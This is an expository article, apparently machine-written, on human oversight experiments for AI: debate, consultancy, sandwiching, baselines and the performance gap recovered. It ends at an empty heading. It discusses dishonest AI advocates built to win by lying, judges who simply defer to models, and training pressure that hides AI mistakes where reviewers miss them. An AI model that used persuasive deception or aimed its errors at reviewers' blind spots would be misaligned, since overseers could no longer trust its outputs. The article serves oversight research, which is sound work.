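# Telling protocol failure apart from participant weakness in human oversight experiments

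## What human oversight experiments test and why a failure is ambiguous

Human oversight experiments test whether a fixed procedure helps people judge answers or work that they could not judge reliably alone. The procedure may be a debate between two experts, a conversation with an AI system, or a way of dividing a hard question among several helpers. The experimenters know the right answers and the participants do not, so the share of correct verdicts shows how much the procedure helped. AI safety researchers run these experiments to find out whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

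The need arises from how developers train such systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a system's outputs, and training steers the system towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks from easiest to hardest. The easiest are tasks that people can do themselves, so a system can learn by copying people. Harder tasks are those that people cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. With the hardest tasks, a person may look at the finished answer and still be unable to say whether it is right, because the flaw is too subtle. The research agenda *Cognitive Science*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives the everyday example of an AI system writing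 code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure in which a judge (a person or a weaker AI system) gives the final verdict on the output of a more capable or better-informed party. The protocol is meant to make up for the judge's missing expertise, but human judges have other limitations too. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention, biased judgement, contested values and weak counterfactual reasoning in *AI alignment is a human problem*. Any of these can lower accuracy in an experiment designed to study something else.

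Disappointing results are therefore hard to interpret. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a comparison procedure with a single advocate produced no gain. Even after the debate, the judges were wrong on more than four questions in ten. This result doesn't show whether a practised and patient reader would have got nearly all the questions right with the same debates, or whether nobody could have done much better.

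### Debate, consultancy, sandwiching and amplification

In debate, two well-informed parties argue for opposing answers before a judge. Suppose Alice tells a traveller not to choose Bali because a passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller, who is the judge, knew neither fact and only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough.

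Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a judge names the winner. Each debater tries only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues supported this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. A judge who can only check a finished answer can settle the problems in a class called NP. The same judge, watching a debate between perfect players, can settle those in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes perfect play at Go with a cap on the number of moves. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake on the small final step. Human debaters and judges meet neither condition, so the claim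 needs to be tested in experiments.

In consultancy, the usual comparison condition, one well-informed party argues for a single answer, and the experimenters usually assign the correct answer half the time. For example, a judge who has not read a story asks someone who has why the captain turned back, and that person defends whichever answer a coin toss selected. The judge must decide whether that answer is correct from the replies and quotations alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline as a worst case of training from human feedback, where a single, possibly dishonest system talks to a person who cannot check it.

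In open consultancy, the AI system instead argues for the answer it prefers. For example, it might tell a layperson which of two readings of a contract clause it believes and defend that reading. A layperson who always agrees will score exactly as well as the system does, so if the system is right three times in four, blind agreement scores 75%, compared with 50% under ordinary consultancy. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) uses this form because it reproduces a real danger, which is that people who know a system is usually right may stop checking.

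Sandwiching is a way of choosing tasks for testing any oversight protocol. The AI system must be more capable at the task than the participants but less capable than the experts who supply the correct answers. For example, people without legal training might question a system about contract law and mark its answers right or wrong. Lawyers who took no part in the questioning would then check the marks. The closer the participants' marks are to the lawyers' own, the more the protocol has helped the participants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same roles, with a non-expert who supervises and an expert who only evaluates, and measures success by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision.

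Amplification means answering a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones that limited workers can answer, then combining the results. For example, someone who must name the largest risks in a hundred-page design document but has no time to read it could ask a different helper about the risks in each chapter, then combine their answers to cover the whole document. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version for AI training in which a person splits the question and combines the answers, while copies of an AI system answer the parts. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with copies of the improved system as helpers. The paper's experiments used a hand-written program in place of the person, so, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, they did not test whether people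 can split up interesting real-world questions.

### People in the roles of machines

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued for studying the human half of these schemes without delay. Because AI systems of the time could not debate in ordinary language, they proposed experiments with two human debaters and a human judge, reasoning that the lessons would carry over when machines replaced the debaters. Many studies have since used AI debaters (Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides), but UK AISI recommends human stand-ins wherever AI systems cannot yet carry out a protocol properly.

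Irving and Askell worried that the success of debate might depend on the judge. A judge who is biased but willing to change course once somebody points out the bias could reach better verdicts with debate than anyone could reach alone, because one of the debaters has a reason to point it out. Another judge might welcome every statement that supports the bias and dismiss the evidence against it, and debaters who want to win would give that judge more such statements. Debate would then improve good judges and make poor ones worse. If so, it would work only for judges above some threshold of ability.

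Condorcet's jury theorem, a related result about voting, shows how amplification can produce a threshold. It concerns independent voters who each have the same chance of being right. If eleven voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. The same voting rule therefore improves or reduces accuracy depending on whether each voter is right more or less than half the time.

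Irving and Askell called their threshold model only an intuition and gave reasons why it might fail. The region between failure and success could be very wide. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also did not know which side of the threshold ordinary people are on. Variation between questions would be especially awkward for experimenters, because a single average would mix questions on which debate helped the judges with questions on which it misled them, and the two effects could cancel.

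*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent. It models skill at the game as flat below a minimum level of general ability, then rising in a straight line, then flat again. In the debate experiments, judges generally improved with general ability, although on one of the four question sets the line was almost flat. All the players were AI models, so the results don't show where the curve would bend for human judges. But if every participant in a human study falls on the lower flat stretch, the more able ones will do no better than the less able, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that ability makes no difference and that the protocol has reached its ceiling.

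Irving and Askell's test of success is whether the *winning* strategy in a debate is honest for a given task and judge, which is different from whether honest debaters win on average. With debaters picked at random, honesty may win merely because none of them has learned to lie well, and practised debaters might discover a lie that works. Training a system to win amounts to a long search for such lies. Experimenters therefore need to make the debaters as good as possible before measuring how the judges fare against them. Even then, as Irving and Askell conceded, there may be a better strategy that nobody found.

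### Accuracy as a function of four things

It helps to write the accuracy that an experiment measures as a function,

A(protocol, judge ability, effort, advocate skill),

with the set of questions held fixed. The debate experiment of Carro and colleagues shows what goes into each place. The protocol was a debate of three turns a side, each of at most 100 words. The judges were non-experts, and each read a single debate, so none had any practice. Their effort is the entry that a reader of such a study can least easily fill in. The advocates were two copies of the same capable model. A change in any of the four could have moved the 57.6%.

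Accuracy rises with the honest advocate's skill and falls with the dishonest advocate's. If both improve equally, accuracy may not change, but if only one improves, any protocol can look good or bad.

Two definitions follow. The protocol limit is the best accuracy a protocol reaches with the ablest, best-trained and most motivated judges who could realistically be used. In terms of the function, it is the highest value of A over all obtainable levels of judge ability and effort, with the protocol and the advocates unchanged. The participant shortfall is the gap between the protocol limit and the accuracy that the people in the experiment reached. So

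observed accuracy = protocol limit − participant shortfall.

The experiment supplies the left-hand side, and both terms on the right are unknown.

A hypothetical example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose judges read debates on two-option questions and are right 60% of the time. Some share of the debates contain enough for a careful reader to settle the question, and the judges follow some share of all debates carefully. A judge answers correctly when both conditions hold and guesses otherwise. If the two conditions are independent, accuracy is 50% plus half the product of the two shares. Suppose also that the best available judges would follow every debate carefully.

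| Invented case | Debates that settle the question | Debates the judges follow carefully | Observed accuracy | Protocol limit | Participant shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor protocol, careful judges | 20% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Some of each | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Good protocol, careless judges | 80% | 25% | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

In every row the two shares multiply to 20%, and observed accuracy depends only on that product. Ten times as many participants of the same kind would measure the 60% more precisely but would not make the rows easier to tell apart. The rows call for different remedies, though. Spending money on training or paying judges is wasteful if the protocol is poor, while a researcher who drops the protocol because of careless judges loses one that works nine times in ten. The column for careful following also combines ability and effort,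 since a judge who cannot follow an argument about probabilities and a judge who does not bother to will guess equally often.

Real studies face the same ambiguity. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave two groups an AI system's answers to questions in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and let both groups check the answers online. One group also received research guidance that the system had written to help people test its claims. The guidance brought no overall advantage. In the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), they name two relevant limitations. Participants may have differed in motivation and engagement, which would be a participant shortfall. Experts also judged much of the guidance unhelpful, which is a defect in what the protocol delivered. We can't tell from the null result how much each contributed, and Recchia and colleagues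 were right to limit their conclusion to the simple protocols and settings they tested.

### Three claims and what would refute each

Whether a low score is a failure depends on which claim the experiment was meant to support. There are at least three possible claims, and papers do not always specify which one.

The possibility claim is that the protocol can work with some judges. It concerns the protocol limit, so a poor average does not refute it. Only a poor result from very able, trained and motivated judges would. Irving and Askell had reason to care about this claim because they saw the work as engineering, in which judges can be trained if they need it and left out if they still do badly, provided that the selection does not introduce bias.

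The deployment claim is that the protocol works with the judges who will be used. If representative judges do poorly on average, the protocol fails this test whatever the cause, even if a few gifted people did well. The numbers could be large, since Irving and Askell could not rule out a need for thousands to tens of thousands of people and as many as tens of millions of short interactions. Who those people are may also matter for reasons other than skill. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with consultancy, whether they held mainstream views or were sceptical of the scientific consensus, but the mainstream group benefited more. An average over both groups would describe a deployment only if the deployment used the same mix of judges.

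The robustness claim is that the protocol withstands the strongest dishonest advocate, so one method of lying that reliably wins refutes it, even if every other liar in the study lost. This matters most when training rewards whatever gets past the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. If so, reviewers' low error rate on ordinary mistakes is poor evidence of how well they will catch the mistakes that remain after training.

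Suppose a researcher wants 80% accuracy. Ordinary judges reach 72% and trained judges reach 88%, but then one debater finds a style of argument that lowers the trained judges' accuracy to 55%. Against debaters of the usual skill, the possibility claim still holds, and the deployment claim holds only if trained people will do the judging. The robustness claim fails for both groups unless somebody finds an answer to the new style. If the trained judges had reached only 70% against the usual debaters, the possibility claim would also have failed, and there would be no reason to spend more on that kind of training.

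### A weakness that everyone shares

Protocol failure seems hardest to tell apart from participant weakness when people in general share the weakness. If nearly everyone is swayed by confident jargon, it seems odd to blame either the debate format or these particular participants. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical manipulation, including jargon, moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

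The protocol limit is defined for judges who could realistically be used, so a weakness that no realistic selection, training or payment can remove is, for practical purposes, a limit on the protocol. This holds even if the protocol would work for a species with better judgement. A weakness that is common among untrained people but disappears after an hour of practice counts as participant shortfall.

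A limit found under one protocol may not hold under another, even with the same participants. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. Irving and Askell saw something similar in informal trials. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who had little chance to interact with the debaters misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest expert never learned what had gone wrong. In a second debate, on a different question, they let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest side. Two debates are weak evidence, but what looked like a weak judge in the first was at least partly the result of too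 little communication between the judge and the debaters.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, makes a theoretical proposal for debates in which human error is systematic and nobody knows where it lies. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction of some pool of questions wrongly. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to defeat her argument. Bob may overwrite the human judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to that small fraction. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob overwrites, so a conclusion that depends on one shared blind spot will fail.

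The weak point is the pool, because skilled debaters may steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet, and human errors could be concentrated there. A reader of the post raised the opposite concern, that Bob might use his whole allowance on the few answers relevant to the dispute, which could make even true statements impossible to defend. The proposal shows that a shared human weakness need not make every protocol fail, but whether this repair leaves enough true statements defensible is an open question.

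### Why good results are ambiguous too

High accuracy can mislead for the same reason, since it may come from unusual judges. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges reached 84% accuracy on debates between people and 74% on consultancies, and every judge in the top half scored at least 90%. The 19 participants, who served as both judges and debaters, included 12 undergraduates from a university debate team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. The result is good evidence for the possibility claim, but much weaker evidence about how a large workforce hired online would perform.

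Judges may also succeed because dishonest advocates argue badly. Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the consultant, and the judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). When they caught it in a bad lie, they could tell which side it had been assigned. Human consultants assigned to argue for the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time. The judges thus succeeded against GPT-4 because it lacked skill as an advocate, and their success would probably shrink as systems learn to argue better. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their result for human debate might have a similar flaw, since their dishonest debaters may have missed winning strategies.

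Irving and Askell ran into the problem in a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the judge sees only a pixel or two of it. The honest player usually won. But a judge could also give each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, and a human liar struggles to invent details that quickly. A machine might not, so if the honest player won that way, the experimenter would learn something about human liars but very little about debate.

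In open consultancy and sandwiching, the judge can also score well by deferring to the model. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants in the first sandwiching experiment gained partly by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This can produce a better score than either the person or the model would get alone, even if the person never catches a model error, which the exercise was meant to help them do.

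Irving and Askell worried more about false success than false failure, and thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one. This is true for the robustness claim, because a lie that convinces capable judges refutes it, regardless of how many honest wins follow. A negative result on the possibility claim is no easier to believe, because it is convincing only if the judges were close to the best anyone could find, and the experimenter has to show that separately.

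## Baselines for the unaided judge, the AI and the expert

Whether 75% accuracy under a protocol is a good result depends on what the judges would have scored without it, what the AI system would have scored without the judges, and what an expert with full knowledge would have scored. A skill baseline is the accuracy of a participant, an AI system or an expert on the same questions without the protocol. Experiments also need to report the accuracy of random guessing and of blind agreement with the AI, because either can produce a respectable score.

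| Baseline | How to obtain it | Wrong conclusion if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Work out what random guessing would score, and what always giving the same answer would score | Judges who score 45% on four-option questions seem to do worse than guessers, who would score 25% |
| Unaided judge | Give similar people the same questions, time and reference material, without the protocol | The protocol gets credit for what the judges already knew |
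| AI alone | Put the questions to the AI system directly, with the best prompting available | Judges seem to improve on a system that would have scored higher without them |
| Simple deference | Score the answers that the AI system favoured during the protocol itself | Agreement with a mostly correct adviser looks like skill at checking it |
| Expert or fully informed judge | Have specialists, or people with the full source text, answer the same questions | Faulty questions look like a failing protocol, or a mediocre protocol looks as good as any could be |

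Chance is an easily forgotten baseline. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people choosing between two statements scored 41.3% before reading the debates, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Their scores then rose by 16.3 points, but just over half of that gain only brought them up to chance. A lopsided answer key causes a different problem, since someone who always picks A will score well if A is usually right. Recchia and colleagues guarded against this in *Confirmation bias* by making A correct exactly half the time, both on the questions their AI system had got right and on those it had got wrong.

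The unaided judge should have everything a judge in the protocol has except the protocol itself. In the main experiment of Recchia and colleagues, the two groups who saw the AI system's answers and then searched the web averaged 73% and 74%. Another ten people, who searched the web without AI help, averaged 73%. Ten people are too few to rule out a difference of several points, and they were not randomly assigned to that condition. But without their result, a reader who knew how specialised the questions were might have credited most of the 74% to the AI.

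The baselines for AI alone and simple deference are equal in open consultancy but not in ordinary consultancy. They can also differ in free conversation, because a system may answer the same question differently depending on how a person asks it. In a chat experiment, Recchia and colleagues found 72 conversations after which people were right about a question that the model had got wrong when asked beforehand. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. Anyone who compared the judges only with the model's earlier answers would have counted these 20 as errors that people caught.

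The expert baseline tests the questions as well as the protocol. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect expert will score only about 90%, so a protocol that scores 88% has almost no room to improve.

### Performance gap recovered

Two of these baselines, unaided accuracy and expert accuracy, show how large a protocol's gain is relative to what was possible. Performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between unaided and expert accuracy that a protocol closes:

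performance gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy).

If judges score 50% alone and 70% with the protocol, and experts score 90%, the protocol has recovered 20 of the 40 points between unaided judges and experts, a score of 50%. The score is zero if the protocol makes no difference and negative if it makes judges worse. It helps compare tasks, since a 10-point gain closes two-thirds of a 15-point gap but only a fifth of a 50-point gap.

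The share of the gap recovered becomes erratic when the gap is small. If unaided judges score 80% and experts 84%, a one-point chance change in the assisted score moves the result by 25 percentage points. Judges can also raise their result by deferring to the AI. Suppose judges guess on two-option questions, the AI is right 75% of the time and experts are always right. Judges who copy every answer from the AI then recover half the gap without overseeing anything. They score zero if deference accuracy, the accuracy of always copying the AI, replaces unaided accuracy in both places in the formula. A study of an AI assistant should report both versions.

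Neither version separates a poor protocol from poor judges. The distance that remains has two parts:

expert accuracy − observed accuracy = (expert accuracy − protocol limit) + participant shortfall.

Baselines supply everything on the left-hand side. To divide it between protocol failure and participant weakness, an experimenter must also find out how well better judges would do with the same protocol. Baselines can't show this because they are measured without the protocol.

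### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, measured most of these baselines in the first sandwiching experiment. They tested whether people chatting with an unreliable AI assistant could answer hard multiple-choice questions better than either could alone. The protocol was only a conversation, in which participants could ask whatever they liked and reset the chat to make the assistant forget its earlier claims.

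The four-option questions came from two collections, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams, so people lack the specialist knowledge to answer them. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Bowman and colleagues allowed only five minutes per question, which made ordinary readers non-experts on the story, while the assistant had the full text.

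Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five participants for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it or any other outside help. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation. The figures for people cover four of the five participants in each task.

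| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, confidence-weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

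With the model's help, the average participant gained 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, or 55% and 63% of the performance gap. The model's score on its own depends heavily on how experimenters prompt it. With the best prompting, the model wrote out 20 lines of reasoning, a second model picked the most promising one, and the answer was based on that line. This raised the model's MMLU score by 8 points and cut the participants' advantage over it from 18 points to 10. If the baseline is the better-prompted model instead of unaided people, assisted participants closed about 40% of the remaining gap on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY.

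The expert figures are less certain than the rest because Bowman and colleagues took them from earlier publications. The 90% for MMLU is the benchmark creators' guess at what a committee of specialists would score. If specialists would actually score 85% on these questions, the pairs recovered 65% of the gap; if specialists would score 95%, the pairs recovered 48%. Some questions may also have been faulty, since pilot tests had found recurring formatting errors in MMLU, though its maintainers then fixed the most systematic ones. The 93.5% for QuALITY comes from a team of readers with no time limit. It is closer to what a fully informed judge would score, but because it is a team's score, the fairest comparison is with the participants' combined vote, which recovered 83% of the gap.

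The baselines were also measured on different sets of questions. People answered one random sample of 100 questions with the model and another without it, while the model alone answered the whole collection. Samples of that size can differ in difficulty by several points, which matters little for a gain of 28 points but more for an advantage of 10.

Bowman and colleagues told participants after each answer whether it was right, so that they could discover which tactics worked. Someone supervising an AI system on unsolved problems would never get this feedback. The feedback does not seem to have taught participants much within the session, since their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half to the second. Everyone worked with the model first, so any general learning would have favoured the unaided condition and made the model look less useful.

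Higher accuracy did not make the combined vote's confidence reliable. On the 84 MMLU questions where the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, only 81% of its answers were correct.

### Two participants who were too good

In each task, one participant did far better without the model than the other four did, scoring 84% against their average of 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Both beat the model's best score. Bowman and colleagues excluded them from all the results.

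Luck cannot explain such scores, because someone whose true accuracy was 57% would typically score within about 5 points of that on 100 questions and would almost never reach 84%. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but they thought, from their other dealings with the two, that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

Sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model, which is a fair reason to exclude people who outscore it. Including them would mix two different situations in one average.

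But because of the exclusion, the experiment shows that conversation helped people who knew less than the model but doesn't show what it does for people who know more. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that leaving out the high scorers made it harder to observe cases in which the assistant fails to help. This matters especially for the protocol limit, which depends on the most capable judges available. A drop from 84% to 78% after the trivia expert talked to a persuasive but mistaken model would have been one of the most informative results in the study.

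There would probably still have been an average gain if the two excluded participants had been included. Unaided accuracy would have been 62.6% on MMLU and 56.7% on QuALITY. If neither participant had gained anything from the model, the average gains would have been 14.6 and 22.6 points, a fifth less than the published ones. The timing of the decision to exclude them is a bigger concern. Participants took the unaided test last, so the scores used to justify the exclusion were collected after the results it affected. Fixing a rule in advance and applying it to separate screening questions avoids the suspicion that somebody chose the rule to suit the outcome, and reporting the averages both ways is easy.

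### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

The participants described careful methods. Some said they asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question, resetting in between, and others said they collected facts and definitions before asking for an answer. Bowman and colleagues thought this cross-examination partly explained the gains. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and interpreted them less favorably in *Confirmation bias*.

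On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. At that rate, a person with an 80% chance of being right without sending any messages would have a 74% chance after five. Accuracy was highest when people did not consult the model. The pattern was stronger in a replication that Bowman and colleagues had run with a better model, where people sent an average of 3.6 messages when they were right and 5.8 when they were wrong. On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy in either dataset.

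Recchia and colleagues took the MMLU pattern as a sign that people had followed a know-or-defer policy. The transcripts are consistent with this but do not prove it. Difficult questions lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so even excellent cross-examination would be associated with lower accuracy if people saved it for the questions that puzzled them.

Some arithmetic shows how far the policy can go by itself. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers, and the AI is right with probability m, independently of what the person knows. Somebody who answers what they know and defers on the rest scores

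k + (1 − k)m.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions (k = 0.3) and, on the rest, accepts the answer of an AI that is right 60% of the time (m = 0.6). Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. The AI alone scores 60%, and the person alone, guessing among four options when stuck, scores 47.5%. The pair beats both by at least 12 points, although nobody has checked the AI's claims. If experts score 90%, this policy closes 58% of the gap between the person alone and the experts, close to what Bowman and colleagues observed.

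On MMLU, participants scored almost exactly what we would expect if they answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. If unaided people guess when they don't know, an accuracy of 57.2% on four-option questions means they knew about 43% of the answers. The model, asked directly, was also right 57.2% of the time. The policy therefore predicts 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, and participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the prediction rises to 80% if we use the best-prompted model. Still, the MMLU result gives no reason to believe that participants did anything more than use what they knew and trust the model otherwise.

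This explanation is less convincing for QuALITY. The formula predicts 72% or 77%, depending on which model score is used, and participants reached 76.8%, so the totals alone cannot exclude deference. But readers had to spend part of their five minutes skimming before they could know anything, and Recchia and colleagues judged that the policy would have been no use on this task. Participants also reported asking the model for a quotation and then looking for it in the story, a check that works even for a reader who had no idea of the answer.

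The gain over the AI alone is k(1 − m), so it shrinks as the AI improves. At m = 0.9 and the same k, the pair scores 93%, a gain of 3 points. The small gain is not by itself evidence against the policy, because the AI makes only ten errors per hundred answers, and a judge who investigated and caught three of them would gain the same 3 points. The two judges differ on questions beyond their own knowledge, which are the questions oversight protocols exist for. There k is zero, so the judge who defers catches no errors, while the one who can check still catches some.

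The assumption of independence also overstates the gain, because common knowledge is easy for AI systems too. In general, the gain equals k multiplied by the AI's error rate on the questions that the person knows. If the AI in the example were right on 80% of those questions, and still on 60% overall, the gain would fall from 12 points to 6.

### Separating checking from deference

An experimenter can tell the two apart by asking judges for an answer and a confidence level before they see anything from the AI. The experimenter can then calculate the know-or-defer score from these first answers, without assuming independence, and use it as another baseline for the protocol to beat. Every condition should include this first step, because it may change how people treat the AI. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams did worse when the AI's answer came before the person's own attempt.

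Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort each case by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. This gives eight patterns, and an exact account of any advantage over the AI:

pair accuracy − AI accuracy = share of cases with a wrong AI and a right final answer − share with a right AI and a wrong final answer.

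Suppose that, out of 100 questions, judges correct the AI's wrong answer on 15 and replace its right answer with a wrong one on another 15. Their accuracy equals the AI's, and researchers who report only total accuracy will conclude that the judges contributed nothing. In fact the judges can find errors but are bad at recognising correct answers, a problem that training might fix. If they had neither corrected nor spoiled any answers, their total accuracy would be the same but the remedy would be quite different.

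The corrections also need to be divided by whether the judge started out right. A judge who was right at the start and stayed right against a mistaken AI has shown knowledge and some firmness. A judge who started out wrong, heard a wrong answer from the AI and still ended with the right one has gained something from the protocol that neither party brought to it. This does happen. In 40 of the 72 conversations that Recchia and colleagues examined, people drew contradictory information out of the model, pieced together the right answer from several of its replies, or both.

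### How often a pair beats the better of the two

Even a know-or-defer gain is far from guaranteed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone.

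People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people, as it does in the situations that oversight protocols are for. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that Cabrera and colleagues ran in the same way. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Without an AI-alone baseline, the hotel study would have reported a 14-point gain over people alone and missed that the combination scored 4 points below the AI.

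Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a related pattern they call a dominance trap, in which people stop correcting an AI that is much stronger than they are. The choice of baseline may also have distorted the published record, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in comparisons with people alone but none in comparisons with the better of the person or the AI alone.

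The experiments in the meta-analysis may understate how well people can do with AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined its 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. In those conditions, people working with AI tended to do slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone (0.12). In the others they tended to do slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The studies being compared also differ in many other ways, and none of them varied feedback experimentally. Still, the comparison suggests one reason why Bowman and colleagues, who gave feedback, got a better result than most.

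*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) followed up the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues with a stronger model and a wider range of tasks. Its 1,886 questions covered knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered them without help, and so did GPT-5-mini. On the 952 test questions, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's 68.9%. A program then chose between the two answers to each question according to how confident each side was. The best version of the program reached 69.3%, about four questions more than the model alone.

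Choosing between the model's answers and the people's could have added little accuracy, because the model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions. A program that always chose correctly would have reached about 78%. If the errors had been independent, that 8.9% would have been nearer 16%. The people also missed most of the questions the model missed, which is why the know-or-defer formula overestimates how well real pairs do. The actual program achieved very little of the possible gain, because the model was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence gave no indication of whether it was right.

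Xu and colleagues also tried helping people directly on the questions where the model was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of 122. About two thirds of the improvement came from questions the model got right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those questions and by 5.3 points on the ones the model got wrong. The smaller gain could easily be chance, but with so few questions, this is weak evidence that people caught no extra errors. Xu and colleagues note that all their participants were laypeople, and that experts might have complemented the model better on the specialist questions.

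Other recent results are mixed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a forecasting tournament about new business ventures, in which combining the best human forecaster with the best model did not improve on the model alone. However, that study merged independent forecasts afterward instead of letting people and models work together. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people worked with a language model to decide how much stock to order, and the pairs scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the two alone. A pair can therefore beat its stronger member even with current models, but experimenters have to show this for each task.

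In a random set of 100 questions like those of Xu and colleagues, the model would be wrong on about 31, and unaided people would be right on only 9 of those. The other 69 can be used to test whether judges reject good answers, but not whether they catch bad ones. An experimenter who wants to measure how well judges catch errors should include more questions that the AI gets wrong than a random sample would, and report accuracy on them separately. The overall score will then no longer match what the judges would achieve in ordinary use, unless the experimenter reweights the two groups of questions to their natural proportions.

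## Selecting and training the judges

To estimate the protocol limit, an experimenter has to find or train judges who are close to the best available. High scores alone don't identify them, because a judge may do well through prior knowledge of the subject rather than skill at weighing arguments.

Suppose two judges each get 80% of two-option questions right after reading debates. The first already knew 60% of the answers, learned nothing from the debates and guessed the rest. The second knew none of the answers and worked out 80% of them from the arguments. On an unfamiliar subject, the first judge would fall to 50% and the second would stay at 80%. Their answers before the debates tell them apart, since the first judge already scores 80% and the second only 50%. If a judge already knows a share k of the answers and has accuracy A after the debates, accuracy on the remaining questions is

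j = (A − k) / (1 − k),

which comes to 50% for the first judge and 80% for the second. A judge whom a persuasive liar talks out of a correct belief gets a lower j, as a measure of judging ability should show.

### Ways to recognise a good judge

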